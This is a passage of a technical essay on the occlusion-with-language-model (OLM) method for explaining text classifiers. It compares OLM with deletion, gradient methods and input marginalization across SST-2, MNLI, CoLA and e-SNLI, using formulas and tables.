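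s(i) = √( Σ p(w | context) · (f(x with w in place i) − μ)² )

Here μ is the average that OLM subtracts from f(x). The original word appears in this formula only as one of the candidates, so OLM-S describes the position rather than the word in it. Harbecke therefore does not recommend OLM-S as a measure of relevance.

OLM-S helps interpret an OLM relevance near zero. Suppose the classifier's output is 0.70 for a review, and the average over replacements for some word is also 0.70. Every replacement may give 0.70, in which case the output doesn't depend on which word is in that position, at least among likely words. Or half the replacements may give 0.40 and half 1.00, in which case the output is very sensitive to the position and the actual word happens to fall in the middle. OLM gives a relevance of 0 in both cases, while OLM-S gives 0 in the first and 0.30 in the second.

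In the review of the glum film, the listed draws give a spread of about 0.49 for "glum", 0.46 for "film", 0.33 for "good" and 0 for the full stop. (Harbecke reports 0.48 as the highest value in the review, based on all the draws.) The maximum possible spread is 0.5, so the predictions for "glum" are about as divided as they can be. For nearly every replacement, the classifier's predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, and it is hardly ever near the average of 0.47.

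*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) uses the square of this quantity, the variance over language-model replacements, to measure how difficult a task is rather than to explain predictions. Simple classifiers should struggle with a task if small changes in many different places can each change the correct answer. In one example, the language model replaces "gorgeous" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" with words such as "brilliant", "stylish" and "charming". These all keep the review fully positive, so the variance is 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" range from "bleak" to "honest", and the variance is 0.58. The classifier's outputs run from −1 to 1, so this variance corresponds to an OLM-S of about 0.38 on the scale of probabilities.

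### The axioms

Harbecke and Alt think that researchers should derive an explanation method from theory and not from experiments, because experiments may end up testing our understanding of the model instead of the model. They therefore check OLM against a list of axioms, which are properties that a good method ought to have. OLM satisfies four of them:

- Class Zero-Sum: a word's relevances over all the classes add up to zero.
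- Implementation Invariance: two classifiers that give the same output for every input get the same explanations. OLM uses only the outputs, so it cannot tell such classifiers apart.
- Linearity: if a classifier's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of other classifiers, its relevances are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Sensitivity-1: a word's relevance equals the change in the prediction when the word is occluded. OLM satisfies this by definition, provided that "occluded" means "replaced by the language model".

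The proof of Class Zero-Sum takes two lines. Write f_c for the probability of class c and r_c(i) for the relevance of word i to that class. Then

Σ_c r_c(i) = Σ_c f_c(x) − Σ_w p(w | context) · Σ_c f_c(x with w in place i)

= 1 − Σ_w p(w | context) · 1 = 0

The second line uses the fact that a classifier's probabilities add up to 1 for every text and that the weights of the replacements also add up to 1.

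Class Zero-Sum conflicts with another well-known axiom, Completeness, which requires the relevances of all the words for a class to add up to the probability of that class. Summed over all words and classes, the relevances must total 1 under Completeness, because the class probabilities add up to 1, but 0 under Class Zero-Sum, because each word's relevances add up to zero across the classes. No method can therefore satisfy both. Harbecke and Alt prefer Class Zero-Sum because it gives the sign of a relevance a clear meaning. If a method gives a word positive relevance for both "positive" and "negative", the reader can't tell which class the word supports.

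Input marginalization satisfies Class Zero-Sum when there are two classes, because the log-odds of one class are the negative of the log-odds of the other. With three classes, as in SNLI, it generally does not. For example, if the class probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 with the original word and average 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 over its replacements, the log-odds relevances are about 2.6, −1.9 and −1.9, which sum to about −1.3 instead of zero.

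However, the axioms are a weak argument for preferring replacement to deletion, because plain deletion scored as a difference of probabilities satisfies all four by the same reasoning. OLM's claimed advantage over deletion is that its comparison sentences are more natural, and none of the axioms concerns naturalness.

### Where the replacements go wrong

The derivation assumes that any word could fill the gap, but the procedure replaces each token with exactly one token. In "The acting is superb", BERT can replace "superb" with "wooden" but not with "a disgrace". Grammar alone can also restrict the choice. If we mask "relies" in a review that says a film "relies on" clichés, the remaining "on" rules out most other verbs. Harbecke points out that the preposition belongs to the verb, so some of the verb's information is still in the sentence. Removing that information properly would mean rephrasing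 the sentence, which might require a model that encodes its meaning and generates a new version.

BERT's vocabulary includes pieces of words as well as whole words. If BERT fills a gap with a piece, the classifier again gets an odd sentence. Harbecke and Alt chose BERT partly because it mostly predicts whole words. Rare words also cause problems for methods that replace one token at a time, such as input marginalization. If BERT splits a rare word into three pieces and we mask only one, the other two may reveal the masked piece. Hahn and colleagues replace whole words or phrases, and require each sample to have as many pieces as the original. This prevents gaps of the wrong size, but also rules out good replacements with more or fewer pieces. Harbecke suggests letting the language model build a replacement out of several pieces.

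A replacement can also be fluent but make no sense for the task. BERT sampled "morning", "lord", "question" and "advice" to replace "film" in "good film , but very glum ." "Good morning , but very glum ." is tolerable English but not a film review, and the classifier rates it as 0.0064 positive. Replacements like this help make "film" the highest-scoring word in the table. Harbecke takes the result as a sign that the strength of "good" depends on the noun after it, which may be right. But these sentences, like sentences with a word removed, may be off-distribution for a classifier trained on film reviews, so its outputs for them may be just as arbitrary.

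The same mismatch is clearer on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. This is because a language model learns mainly from grammatical sentences and tends to repair ungrammatical ones. In "John paid me against the book", BERT replaces "against" with "for", and the classifier changes its verdict from ungrammatical to grammatical, so "against" is reasonably marked as relevant. In a grammatical sentence, however, BERT seldom suggests a word that would break the grammar, so the words that keep the sentence correct receive little relevance.

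One remedy is to adapt the language model to the task. Hahn and colleagues trained theirs further on the texts of their short-text tasks, including the film reviews, to make its replacements more typical of those texts. Harbecke proposes training a second network to classify whether a sentence could come from the dataset, and using its output to filter or reweight the replacements. Either method would probably remove "good morning" from the film reviews, but the language model's probabilities would still be inexact, and the errors are likely to accumulate when several words are missing at once.

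## How much do the explanations change, and what does the change depend on?

A classifier built on a modern language model might represent a deleted word as missing information, and its prediction might then be close to the average over likely replacements. If so, plain deletion would give nearly the same relevances as OLM with far fewer runs of the classifier, and OLM's theoretical advantages would make no practical difference. Harbecke gives this possibility as a reason for comparing the two methods' scores.

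### Correlations between the methods

Harbecke and Alt explained classifiers based on RoBERTa. They used a large version for MNLI, with 90.2% accuracy, and smaller ones for SST-2 (94.5%) and CoLA. They generated the replacement words with BERT. For each sentence in the development sets, which are labelled texts held back from training, they calculated every word's relevance to the correct class under several methods. They then computed the Pearson correlation between each pair of methods' scores for that sentence and averaged it over all sentences. The Pearson coefficient is 1 if one set of scores is a stretched or shifted copy of the other, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

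| Pair of methods | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLM and plain deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| OLM and the unknown-word token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| plain deletion and the unknown-word token | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| OLM and OLM-S | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

On all three tasks, deleting a word and replacing it with the unknown-word token give explanations that agree more with each other than either does with OLM's. Sampling replacements from a language model therefore changes the explanations, so deletion is not a substitute for it. But the two simpler methods also differ considerably from each other. On SST-2, the correlation with deletion is 0.64 for the unknown-word token and 0.52 for OLM, so much of the difference between OLM and deletion may be what any change in the removal method would produce.

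The results also vary widely between sentences, which the averages don't show. The two methods give very different explanations for "good film , but very glum .", where deletion gives nearly all the relevance to "good". If deletion gives the other words exactly zero, the correlation for this review is only about 0.1, much lower than usual.

A correlation doesn't show which method is right. Harbecke suggests that the correlation between sensible methods should be clearly above 0 and clearly below 1, because two unrelated explanations are unlikely to both be very good, and two identical ones are redundant. OLM meets this standard, but so would a copy of the deletion scores with some random noise added. The correlation with OLM would also stay the same if deletion raised every relevance in a review by 0.2 because the classifier reacts badly to damaged text. The study therefore cannot detect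 a uniform penalty for ungrammatical text, which is the distortion in Harbecke and Alt's thought experiment.

All three methods agree less with one another on CoLA than on SST-2. The correlation between OLM and deletion is 0.27 lower, and the correlation between deletion and the unknown-word token is 0.29 lower. Harbecke takes the low figures for CoLA as a hint that this dataset is a special case for OLM, but the second drop doesn't involve OLM.

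OLM agrees with OLM-S even though OLM-S measures only the spread of the predictions over the replacements. For a confident classifier, this agreement follows mostly from arithmetic. Suppose the prediction is 1 for the original text and either 1 or 0 for each replacement. If a share q of a word's replacements gives 0, the word's OLM relevance is q and its OLM-S relevance is √(q(1 − q)), which rises with q until q reaches one half. Both measures therefore rank the words in the same order as long as fewer than half of each word's replacements change the prediction.

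### A word that matters only under replacement

The review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" has a word whose relevance depends on the method. Harbecke and Alt report that "forced" gets a high relevance for "negative" only from OLM and OLM-S. When they delete it, "familiar and thoroughly condescending" remains, and the classifier still rates the text as negative. BERT drew sixteen replacements for "forced" at least twice in 100 draws, including these:

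| Replacement for "forced" | Number of draws | Probability of "negative" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| familiar | 9 | 1 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| cold | 3 | 1 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.074 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
| old | 2 | 1 |
| sweet | 2 | 0.00019 |
| beautiful | 2 | 0.00014 |

The sixteen replacements account for 43 draws, and their predictions average 0.55. The prediction for the original review is close to 1, so these draws give "forced" a relevance of about 0.45. The other 57 draws could put the relevance anywhere from 0.20 to 0.76. The upper end equals the highest relevance that Harbecke and Alt report for any token in this review.

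Replacing "forced" with "warm" gives "Warm, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which is still unfavorable, but the classifier labels it positive with near certainty. One complimentary adjective at the start outweighs "thoroughly condescending" at the end. Deletion misses this weakness because it never puts a compliment in that position. Both methods are correct about "forced", but they measure different things. Deletion shows that the negative prediction doesn't need the word, and replacement shows that many other words in its place would have overturned that prediction.

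*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) makes a similar argument about models that write text. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and we want to know which words explain "noir". The French words already written get most of the relevance if they are allowed to receive it, because they help to predict the next word. If only the English prompt can receive relevance, "black" gets the most. The model, the text and the explanation method (Integrated Gradients, described below) are the same in both cases. On 120 factual questions, the words a model had already generated received 29% of the total relevance and the question received 25%. It would be a mistake to read such scores as an explanation in terms of the prompt, but the scores are not wrong.

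Nguyen treats classifiers as the simple case because they have a single output to explain. The example of "forced" suggests that, even for classifiers, a word's relevance has no definite meaning until we specify what replaces it.

### Gradient methods

Another family of explanations uses the gradient instead of removing words. The gradient measures how fast the classifier's output changes when the numbers in a word's embedding change very slightly. Harbecke and Alt tested three such methods. Sensitivity Analysis takes the absolute size of the gradient, and Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the embedding. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, usually an embedding of zeros, to the actual embedding, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. Each method produces a score for every number in the embedding, and the sum of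 these scores is the word's relevance.

| Gradient method | Correlation with OLM (MNLI, SST-2, CoLA) | Correlation with plain deletion (MNLI, SST-2, CoLA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity Analysis | 0.27, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.23, 0.21, 0.02 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | −0.05, 0.01, 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.34, 0.37, 0.18 |

Harbecke and Alt had a theoretical reason to expect disagreement. A vocabulary has finitely many tokens, each with its own embedding, and texts have a limited length, so the possible texts are finitely many isolated points in the continuous embedding space. A gradient describes how the classifier behaves around these points, at inputs that no text can produce. Photographs are different, because a slightly altered photograph is still a photograph. Harbecke and Alt conclude that explanations of text classifiers should not rely on gradients.

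The low correlations are weak evidence for this argument, because they don't show which methods are wrong and because the gradient methods also correlate poorly with each other. The correlation between Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients is 0.00 on MNLI, 0.04 on SST-2 and 0.12 on CoLA.

Harbecke acknowledges a gap in this argument. If training has made the classifier's output change smoothly between the embeddings of real words, its behaviour in the empty space around a text may be a good guide to its behaviour at neighbouring texts. Harbecke says researchers must check this for each classifier before they use gradients.

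One later study suggests that gradients can be informative. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) used Integrated Gradients on a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on pursuing goals. Three psychologists judged the highlighted words in 178 texts. They found that the highlighting caught much of the agentic wording in the great majority of texts, with false alarms in about a fifth. However, they saw the scores only after Aghababaei and colleagues had removed every score whose sign disagreed with the overall rating, hidden those below the average and merged words such as "not" with the words they negate. The result shows that the processed highlights looked sensible to experts, which is weaker than showing that the gradients reflect how the model works.

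Integrated Gradients also requires a stand-in for the missing word, called the baseline. Aghababaei and colleagues tried zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average of all embeddings. When they removed the highest-ranked words, the model's output changed by similar amounts for all four baselines, though the mask token was consistently the worst. The baselines could still rank the words differently despite similar results on this test.

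By contrast, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) recommends the mask token as the baseline for a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions. Training masks tokens at every position, so the model learns to treat the mask as a sign that a position holds no information. The paper argues that autoregressive models have no such baseline, since zeros and padding are off-distribution for them. RoBERTa is normally fine-tuned without mask tokens, which may explain the mask's poor result there. Harbecke and Alt's objection still applies to the points between the baseline and the word, because even the diffusion model is trained on masks and real tokens but never on a blend of the two.

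### Repairing bad sentences without breaking good ones

BERT's replacements tend to make unacceptable sentences acceptable but rarely make acceptable ones unacceptable, so Harbecke expected much higher relevances in the unacceptable sentences of CoLA. To compare the two groups fairly, Harbecke kept only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.9, which limited every relevance to between −0.1 and 1.

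| | 165 unacceptable sentences | 678 acceptable sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average relevance of a word | 0.275 | 0.038 |
| Sum of the relevances in a sentence | 1.89 | 0.304 |
| Highest relevance in a sentence | 0.893 | 0.172 |

A typical unacceptable sentence contains at least one word for which BERT's replacements almost always reverse the classifier's verdict, whereas replacing any one word in a typical acceptable sentence reverses it far less often. Deleting words or replacing them with the unknown-word token produces higher relevance scores in acceptable sentences than in unacceptable ones, probably because these changes damage the grammar.

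Part of the difference in relevance between acceptable and unacceptable sentences would appear even with perfect replacements. The weighted relevances of the possible words at a position sum to zero, so a rare outcome must have larger relevances than a common one. With 678 acceptable sentences and 165 unacceptable ones, replacements that matched CoLA exactly would give words in the unacceptable sentences roughly four times as much relevance as words in the acceptable ones. The actual ratio is about seven. This comparison is rough, because Harbecke left out sentences that the classifier got wrong or was unsure about, but it suggests that the averages alone exaggerate BERT's bias. Harbecke also warns against expecting symmetry, because there are many more ways to build an unacceptable sentence than an acceptable one.

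The individual sentences are clearer evidence. In "John paid me against the book", replacing "against" with "for" was only one of BERT's frequent repairs:

| Original word | Replacements that made the classifier accept the sentence |
| --- | --- |
| paid | pushed, pressed |
| me | damages, taxes |
| against | for |

After each of these changes, the classifier's probability of "unacceptable" was below 0.001. The original sentence is wrong because "paid" doesn't go with "against the book", so changing either part can fix it, and no single word is solely responsible. The relevance of "me" is harder to justify, because part of it comes from the classifier confidently accepting "John paid taxes against the book", which is doubtful English.

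Harbecke also shows three acceptable sentences chosen at random. In two of them, "This teacher is a genius" and a sentence about the weather, no word has a relevance above 0.08. In the third, "to die is no fun", the highest relevance is 0.49. Only one of BERT's frequent replacements in the three sentences changed the classifier's verdict, by turning the third sentence into "to eat is no fun". That sentence is just as grammatical as the original, so the classifier was wrong to reject it, and the high relevance came at least partly from this mistake.

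### The verb test

Harbecke ran a further experiment on data in which the important word is known in advance. FAVA, a dataset of sentences built around particular verbs, contains pairs such as "michael poured the soup into the bucket", which is acceptable, and "michael poured the bucket with the soup", which is not. "Filled" would allow the second construction but not the first, so the verb decides whether each sentence works. The classifier had learned its task from CoLA and labelled 84.3% of the FAVA sentences correctly. Keeping again only correct predictions with a probability of at least 0.9, Harbecke found these average relevances:

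| | Unacceptable sentences | Acceptable sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbs | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| All words | 0.115 | 0.043 |

Verbs have about three and a half times the relevance of the average word in unacceptable sentences, and more than twice the relevance in acceptable ones. A verb's relevance in one sentence of a pair has a weak negative correlation (−0.134) with its relevance in the other. This suggests that OLM does not simply assign high relevance to verbs everywhere, which would tend to make the correlation positive.

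The test compares the verb with the average word, which is a weak baseline because the average includes articles and prepositions. BERT can often predict these from the context, so they tend to score low under OLM. Comparing verbs with nouns would be more convincing. Harbecke also gives the averages only for OLM, so they don't show that deletion would be any worse at finding the verb. The averages still show that OLM can pick out a decisive word even on a task poorly suited to its language model.

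### Changing the language model

Harbecke used one language model throughout, because trying several with different classifiers would have taken too much computation. Kim and colleagues kept the classifier fixed, a BERT model for SST-2, and explained the same sentences with four different sets of replacement probabilities:

- Uniform: every token in the vocabulary is equally likely.
- Word frequency: each token is as likely as it is in the training data, whatever the context.
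- Pretrained: BERT predicts the token from the context.
- Fine-tuned: BERT does the same after two further rounds of training on the film reviews in SST-2.

The explanations were of little use with uniform probabilities for the replacement words, and using word frequencies instead made them only slightly clearer. Pretrained BERT highlighted the words that carry sentiment but also gave high relevances to "film" and "movie". Fine-tuning BERT reduced the relevance of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007 on the log-odds scale in one example, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321 in another. Kim and colleagues judged these explanations by looking at a few sentences, and they expect results to become "more plausible" as language models improve.

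The classifier was the same in all four cases, so the scores changed only because the comparison sentences did. Fine-tuning probably lowered the scores in two ways. It should make BERT less likely to suggest unsuitable words such as "morning" in place of "film". It should also make BERT predict "film" itself more often, and replacing a word with itself adds nothing to its relevance. Suppose every other replacement lowers the classifier's probability by 0.3. If BERT gives "film" a probability of 0.40, the relevance of "film" as a difference of probabilities is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If fine-tuning raises BERT's probability for "film" to 0.95, the relevance drops to 0.015, although the classifier responds to each replacement as before. Kim and colleagues' figures don't separate the two effects.

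Kim and colleagues prefer the new score for "film" because the word should contribute little to the sentiment of a review. That is an expectation about the task, and a classifier may violate it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the new score makes the explanation more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. A better argument for fine-tuning is that the formula requires the probabilities of the texts on which people will use the classifier. If they will use it only on film reviews, its response to "good morning" is irrelevant and should not affect the score. But someone checking the classifier for odd behavior may want to know about such responses, and a score of 0.007 could falsely reassure them.

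### Likely replacements or neutral ones?

In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) questions whether likely words are the right comparison. A BERT classifier rates Lu's example, "plot is fun but confusing", as negative. Lu computed Shapley values for the example, replacing removed words either with random words or with words predicted from the context. Both versions identified "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words but often misplaced "plot" and "but".

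Lu traces the errors to replacements that carry sentiment of their own. The classifier gives "plot is fun but brief" a probability of 0.03 for "negative", but replacing "plot" with "practice" raises this to 0.51. Compared with such a replacement, "plot" seems to make the review more positive, although Lu's reference ranks it as the second strongest contributor to "negative". Lu therefore gives more weight to replacements that carry little information about the class. In the review of the glum film, this would presumably reduce the influence of "bad", which accounted for most of the relevance of "glum".

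The reference ranking is open to question, because Lu obtained it by testing rankings that language researchers had proposed. Lu's remedy also changes what the score means. A relevance score compares the word with what the context leads us to expect when the replacements are likely words, and with the absence of sentiment when they are neutral. The second comparison is probably closer to what most readers have in mind when they see a word highlighted as positive, but it loses the link to real text that justified the average.

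Newer and much larger language models have not made the choice of generator unimportant. Mihaila and colleagues adapt LIME so that a large language model fills the gaps left by the removed words, and they compare the resulting relevances with words that people had highlighted. Their measure is the probability that a highlighted word scores higher than one without highlighting, so 0.5 is chance level. They repeated the test with three generators on 50 texts from each of three datasets, one of which, HateXplain, consists of offensive posts:

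| Generator or method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.598 | 0.626 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.550 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.544 | 0.659 |
| Integrated Gradients, for comparison | 0.665 | 0.540 | 0.579 |

Mihaila and colleagues conclude that their method does not depend on one particular generator, since it beats ordinary LIME with all three. But on SST-2 and HateXplain, it beats Integrated Gradients only with Claude or Gemini, and loses with GPT-4.1. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the comparison uses only 50 texts per dataset. The scores also measure agreement with people, which shows how plausible the explanations are rather than how faithful they are to the classifier.

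Mihaila and colleagues' method could in principle overcome OLM's weakness on CoLA. For half of the samples, they instruct the generator to push the text towards a different label, so it could make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, which BERT seldom does. However, they tested only unacceptable sentences from CoLA, which the generator would have to repair to change the label.

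## Why do predictable words receive almost no relevance?

Pham and colleagues illustrate a weakness of language-model replacement with an example from e-SNLI. The premise is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", the hypothesis is "A group of people prepare cars for racing", and the correct label is "contradiction". When "hot" is masked, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 and its next choice, "compressed", 0.0001. The average over replacements then comes almost entirely from the original sentence, so "hot" gets a relevance close to zero however much the classifier depends on it.

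### The factor 1 − q

Write q for the probability that the language model gives to the original word, and m for the average prediction over all the other words, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The original word contributes q · f(x) to the full average and the other words contribute (1 − q) · m, so

r(i) = f(x) − [q · f(x) + (1 − q) · m] = (1 − q) · (f(x) − m)

The difference f(x) − m is the change in the prediction when another word replaces the original. The factor 1 − q is the probability that the language model samples a different word. Since f(x) and m both lie between 0 and 1, the relevance is at most 1 − q in magnitude, which is 0.0003 for "hot".

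Zero is the correct relevance for a word the classifier ignores, but a score near zero can also mean that BERT predicted the word. For example, one hypothetical classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.99 if the premise contains "hot" and 0.10 if it doesn't, while another gives 0.99 regardless. BERT gives words other than "hot" a total probability of 0.0003, so the relevance of "hot" is 0.0003 × 0.89, or about 0.0003, for the first classifier and 0 for the second. OLM would usually give exactly zero for both, even though the first depends entirely on the word, because there is a 97% chance that all 100 of its draws are "hot".

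Pham and colleagues also counted how often BERT restores the tokens that people marked as important, and averaged the probabilities of its correct guesses:

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT's first choice is the original token | 49% | 59% | 65% |
| The same, among tokens that people marked as important | 41% | 43% | 69% |
| Average probability of the original token when it is the first choice | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

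On SST and e-SNLI, the tokens that people consider important are harder to predict than the rest, so their relevance can be higher. On MultiRC they are slightly easier to predict, perhaps because people marked whole sentences there, including articles and prepositions. When BERT's first choice is a different token, q must be below 0.5, so the limit on relevance is above 0.5. This applies to about half the tokens in SST, so many tokens can still receive high scores.

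The low relevance of predictable words matters more in tasks where the evidence is repetition, because the repetition that supports the label also makes the repeated words easy to guess. In one e-SNLI pair labelled "entailment", both sentences state that two farmers are working on John Deere equipment. BERT restores "equipment" with a probability of 0.988, likely helped by the copy in the other sentence.

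The average absolute scores only partly fit this account. On a scale from −1 to 1, MultiRC tokens average 0.02 under input marginalization and 0.09 under plain deletion. On SST the averages are 0.17 and 0.22, but on e-SNLI both are 0.15, even though BERT guesses more tokens correctly there than on SST.

### The limit on the log-odds scale

Pham and colleagues conclude that a probability of 0.81 for the original word limits its relevance to 0.19. But 0.81 is an average, so some words can have a relevance above 0.19. For example, a word that BERT restores with a probability of 0.6 could have a relevance of 0.4.

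The bound also applies only to differences of probabilities, whereas input marginalization, the method that Pham and colleagues are criticising, uses log-odds. On that scale, the relevance is largest when every other word gives a prediction of 0, and it then equals

log₂ [ (1 − q · f(x)) / (q · (1 − f(x))) ]

This depends on f(x) as well as q, and for any q below 1 it grows without limit as f(x) approaches 1. For a classifier with f(x) = 0.999, the largest possible scores are:

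| Original word | q | Largest difference of probabilities | Largest difference of log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hot | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.4 |
| air | 0.9877 | 0.012 | 3.7 |
| balloons | 0.9628 | 0.037 | 5.3 |
| a word with q = 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 7.9 |

In the last row, the average prediction falls only from 0.999 to 0.809, but the odds fall from 999 to about 4. If f(x) were 0.9, the limit in that row would be only 1.7. High scores occur in practice. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, input marginalization gives "shimmering" a score of 8.4.

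The objection therefore holds on the log-odds scale only for words that BERT is almost certain to restore, such as "hot". Pham and colleagues also report near-zero scores for "air" and "balloons". If the classifier was very confident, predictability alone doesn't explain those scores. A simpler explanation is that BERT's main alternatives were "water" for "air" and "balloon" for "balloons". People preparing water balloons are still not preparing cars, so a good classifier should hardly react to these changes.

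### Randomising the classifier

Pham and colleagues support their criticism with a test that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test is to replace a network's learned parameters with random numbers and explain the same input again. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods for explaining image classifiers fail this test. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, produced almost the same picture for a trained network as for a random one, and its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

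Pham and colleagues randomised only the final layer of their classifiers, which converts BERT's internal representation into class probabilities. They then compared each token's score before and after:

| | Plain deletion | Input marginalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores that changed sign, SST-2 | 71% | 62% |
| Scores that changed sign, e-SNLI | 56% | 50% |
| Average change in size, SST-2 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
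| Average change in size, e-SNLI | 0.26 | 0.16 |

They conclude that input marginalization is less sensitive to the classifier, and attribute this to the near-zero scores of predictable words. The formula explains this as far as the size of the scores is concerned. The factor 1 − q comes from the language model, so it is the same before and after, and it shrinks the two scores and the difference between them. The result confirms that the limit has an effect in practice, but it is not a separate reason to distrust the method.

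A word's predictability doesn't explain the sign of its relevance. Because 1 − q is never negative, the relevance is positive whenever f(x) is greater than m. This is also true of log-odds.

One possible explanation is that deletion distorts the relevance scores. The trained classifier may lean towards "negative" on text damaged by deletion, which would raise every word's relevance in a positive review. If a random final layer leaned the other way, many signs would flip together. The test would count these flips as sensitivity, even though they come from the distortion that replacement is supposed to remove. Pham and colleagues' figures don't show whether this happened.

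It is also unclear whether more sign changes are better. If the scores before and after were unrelated, and positive and negative scores were equally common, half the signs would differ by chance. A rate of 100% would mean that every score had changed sign, so the two explanations would be closely related.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that randomisation tests cannot rank explanation methods. Random noise gets an excellent score on the similarity measure commonly used for images, because two samples of noise never look alike. Guided Backpropagation does poorly in the randomisation test, but it was much better than three gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, at finding the parts of a photograph that change the prediction when covered.

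Binder and colleagues also point out that the layers below the randomised ones work as before. If those layers don't respond to a feature, its relevance should be near zero whatever the final layer is. Pham and colleagues left all of BERT's layers below the final one intact, so some scores should have stayed near zero. This could be true of "hot", but we can't determine that from the test.

Passing the test is not strong evidence for a method either. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied it to a BERT classifier for SST-2 in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. After randomisation, the Integrated Gradients explanations no longer resembled the originals, although the method's explanations for images had kept much of their structure. Integrated Gradients therefore passes the test on text, yet Harbecke and Alt reject it for text on theoretical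 grounds.

Adebayo and colleagues designed the test to reject methods whose explanations do not depend on the model. Input marginalization's explanations do depend on the model, since most of its scores on SST-2 changed sign. The evidence against the method is instead its formula, which makes the scores of some words near zero whatever the classifier does.

### Information added or reliance on the word?

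Harbecke defends the low scores by arguing that a word gives the classifier hardly any additional information if the language model predicts it with very high probability. This fits the purpose of OLM, because Harbecke and Alt interpret a word's relevance as the value of the information it adds. For example, anyone who reads that people are preparing "___ air balloons" for takeoff already knows that the missing word is "hot". In information theory, the surprise of a word with probability q is −log₂ q bits, which is 0.0004 bits for "hot" and 1 bit for a word with a probability of one half.

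We think this is a good defence of the score as a measure of how much a word adds to what the context already implies. But BERT can predict "hot" from the context, and the classifier may not be able to. The invented classifier that checks for "hot" ignores "air balloons", so it would lose all its evidence if "hot" were missing. When q is close to 1, the score can't show whether a classifier relies on a word, because the factor 1 − q brings the score close to zero either way.

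Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) draw a similar distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* for models that use tables of features. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to. To simulate this case with real loan data, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from a method that ignores correlations between features than when it came from one that accounts for them.

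A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug has little interest in any particular model. In a simulation with real gene measurements, the method that uses correlations found more of the genes that determined the response. But Chen and colleagues think explaining the model is the right choice for most applications.

Their correlation-based method, the conditional Shapley value, can also credit a feature that the model never uses. Replacing a single word errs only by giving too little relevance to words that the classifier does use.

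The problem gets worse when several words imply each other. *MCIR* (2026) examines a feature that is an imperfect copy of another. If the score for the copy takes the original into account, the copy gets zero because it adds nothing. If the score for the original also takes the copy into account, both scores approach zero as the copy becomes perfect. "Hot", "air" and "balloons" are similarly redundant, because BERT can guess each of them from the other two. The whole phrase shows the classifier what the people are preparing, but each word adds little to the other two.

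### Leaving out the original word

One fix is to exclude the original word from the candidates and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1. The relevance is then f(x) − m, which is the old relevance divided by 1 − q. Predictability no longer lowers the relevance of a word that the classifier relies on, and a word that it ignores still gets zero. In the invented example, the relevance of "hot" rises from 0.0003 to 0.89.

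Pham and colleagues mention this repair but object that the remaining candidates have a combined probability of practically zero. Inserting such implausible words would again produce the off-distribution inputs that replacement was meant to avoid. This is a serious concern for "hot", because the explanation would depend on how BERT divides a probability of 0.0003 among more than 30,000 tokens, with about a third of the weight going to "compressed air balloons".

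The objection is much weaker for a word with probability q = 0.81, because the alternatives have a combined probability of only 0.19. An unlikely word can also make a readable sentence, as "water" does in place of "air".

Near-synonyms are also a problem. If "balloons" is excluded as a replacement, about 76% of the remaining weight goes to "balloon", so the relevance would stay low even if the classifier relied heavily on the mention of balloons.

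Harbecke's review "good film , but very glum ." shows the effect of the repair on a real classifier. The following relevances use only the replacements that BERT drew at least twice:

| Word | Draws that restored the word | Relevance with the original included | Relevance with the original excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | 34 of 75 | +0.24 | +0.44 |
| , | 84 of 88 | 0.00 | +0.09 |
| but | 87 of 94 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
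| very | 10 of 68 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| . | 100 of 100 | 0.00 | undefined |

"Film" and "glum" keep their relevances of 0.57 and 0.51, because neither word appears among its own listed replacements. The relevance of "good" rises almost as high, which seems reasonable for the only word of praise in the review. But the comma now has a relevance of 0.09, about the same as the comma in Kim and colleagues' example got with the padding token. That score comes from four draws, two of "art" and two of "quality", and "good film art but very glum" hardly sounds natural. The full stop has no score, because BERT never drew anything else in its place.

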